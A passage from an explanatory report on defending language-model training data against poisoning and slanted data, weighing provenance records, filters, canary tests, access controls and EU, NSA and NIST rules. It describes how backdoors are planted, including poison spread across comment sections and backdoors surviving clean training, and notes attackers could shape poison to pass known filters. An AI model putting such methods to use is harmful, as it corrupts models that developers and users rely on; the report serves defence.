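Records of origin work well against both threats, and basic records take little storage. If a web address and a date take 200 bytes, records for a billion documents take 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend recording which model wrote each piece of synthetic text, because such text can pass hidden traits from one model to another. A complete history of training takes far more storage. A model with 5 trillion parameters takes up 10 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so saving it after each of 100,000 training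 steps would take a million terabytes. Banerjee and Aarne expect storage to be a major obstacle.

Limiting how much data comes from each source is probably more useful for fine-tuning data than for data from the open web. A developer who buys less from each supplier weakens attacks that need a large share of the data, such as the faint biases that Draganov and colleagues planted. But a backdoor planted through web data needs only a few hundred documents, and an attacker can put each one on a different site. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* describes a route through comment sections that could in principle affect 0.13% of the documents in Common Crawl, about twice Wikipedia's share of a recent training corpus.

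Trusted late-stage data is valuable but can't be the only protection, because the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents survived several stages of clean training. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers check late-stage data less carefully than web text. They think companies are well aware of attacks through the web but may underestimate the risk from their own staff and suppliers. If so, checking late-stage data is a promising use of defensive spending, since the datasets are small enough to check closely and the checks would also find honest mistakes.

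Defences can be more useful in combination than alone. If a separate filter caught 99% of the comment poison that ordinary filters miss, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the training data would have to try about 19 million pages instead of 190,000. A filter that caught 99.9% would raise the number to 190 million. Banerjee and Aarne use similar arithmetic to emphasise how little poison an attacker needs. They calculate that 287 million poisoned tokens, or 0.00029% of a corpus of 100 trillion, would be enough even against a 99.9% filter. But that is roughly 250,000 documents, which would be much harder to place unnoticed than 250. Both calculations assume that the attacker can't design poison to avoid the filter.

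Published sources mostly describe the burden of defences without numbers, but the computation that some defences need is easy to estimate. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, while reading or writing a token takes about two. If a model with 50 billion parameters rewrote the whole corpus for one with 5 trillion, reading and writing would take 4 × 50 billion operations per token, compared with 6 × 5 trillion for training. That is about 0.7% of the training computation. Using the smaller model only to read and judge each document would take half as much. These figures are optimistic, because writing text uses hardware less efficiently than training does, but they suggest that losing text may be a bigger drawback than the extra computation.

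Access controls mainly address poisoning. Banerjee and Aarne suggest requiring two or more people to approve changes to a dataset, keeping logs that nobody can alter, and using digital fingerprints to confirm that a released model is the one the company tested. They warn that many of these measures slow research. For example, dividing knowledge of the filters among several teams hinders a dishonest employee but may also make the filters worse.

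Canary testing is an inexpensive measure that would help a developer decide how to spend the rest of its defensive budget. The developer deliberately adds known bad records to the data to see whether the filters catch them. Banerjee and Aarne propose this to discover whether someone has sabotaged the filters. It could also estimate m for both threats if the test records included false or slanted pages as well as poison. If the filters caught 60 of 100 test records, the true detection rate for records of that kind would probably be between 50% and 70%. The developer would have to remove the test records before training, and the result would be weak evidence about how well the filters would catch a new kind of attack.

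Shared defences are more attractive when the frequency of attacks is uncertain. Suppose that, in the invented example, a million dollars spent on records of origin would lower the chance of escape by 3 percentage points for poisoning and half a point for unreliable data. Each reduction is smaller than a specialised measure would achieve, but together they would save $4.25 million, with $3 million from poisoning and $1.25 million from unreliable data. The specialised measures would save $4 million against poisoning or $2.5 million against unreliable data. Shared protection remains the best choice as long as serious attacks come more often than once every 12 years and less often than once every four. A developer who can't tell whether attacks fall within that range has good reason to buy shared protection first, then to protect the small datasets and internal systems where one person could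 do the most damage.

### What the authorities ask for and developers disclose

The EU's AI Act imposes separate duties for the two threats. Article 10 requires the training data for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. It also requires providers to consider where the data came from and what biases it might contain. Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning.

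The separation makes sense, because a dataset could meet any realistic standard for errors and still contain enough poison for a backdoor.

Neither duty applies yet. The EU amended the Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the main change concerns the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, which include both articles. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products. The delay was partly meant to give companies time to obtain the technical standards, which experts are still writing.

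Articles 10 and 15 of the EU AI Act apply when a company uses AI in a high-risk system, so they don't cover a frontier model merely because it is powerful. A separate chapter requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. It also requires developers whose models pose systemic risk to provide adequate cybersecurity.

The voluntary 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partners covers the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and drift, so it addresses both attacks and some innocent faults. Its advice to track the origin of data and verify that files have not changed helps against both poisoning and accidental corruption. NIST's taxonomy, also voluntary, classifies attacks and the defences against them, so a developer who based a budget on it alone would leave out honest errors. Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to add practical security guidance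 for frontier models. They also want the US government to organise exercises in which security companies try to poison such models, which would help to replace guesses about m with measurements.

Developers' public statements about slant are largely promises about how a model should behave. Finke and Casper quote Anthropic as wanting its model Claude to be "unbiased and even-handed" and not to favour the company's interests, and OpenAI as forbidding its assistant to steer users through selective emphasis or by leaving out viewpoints. Both companies have begun to test their models for political bias, according to Banerjee and Aarne. The promises give outsiders a standard for judging a model's answers, but don't show how much slanted text the developer removed from its training data.

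Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping the details of poison filters confidential, because an attacker who knows how a filter works can prepare text that passes it. A developer could still publish the share of test poison that its filters caught and the amount of good text they discarded, without explaining how the filters work.
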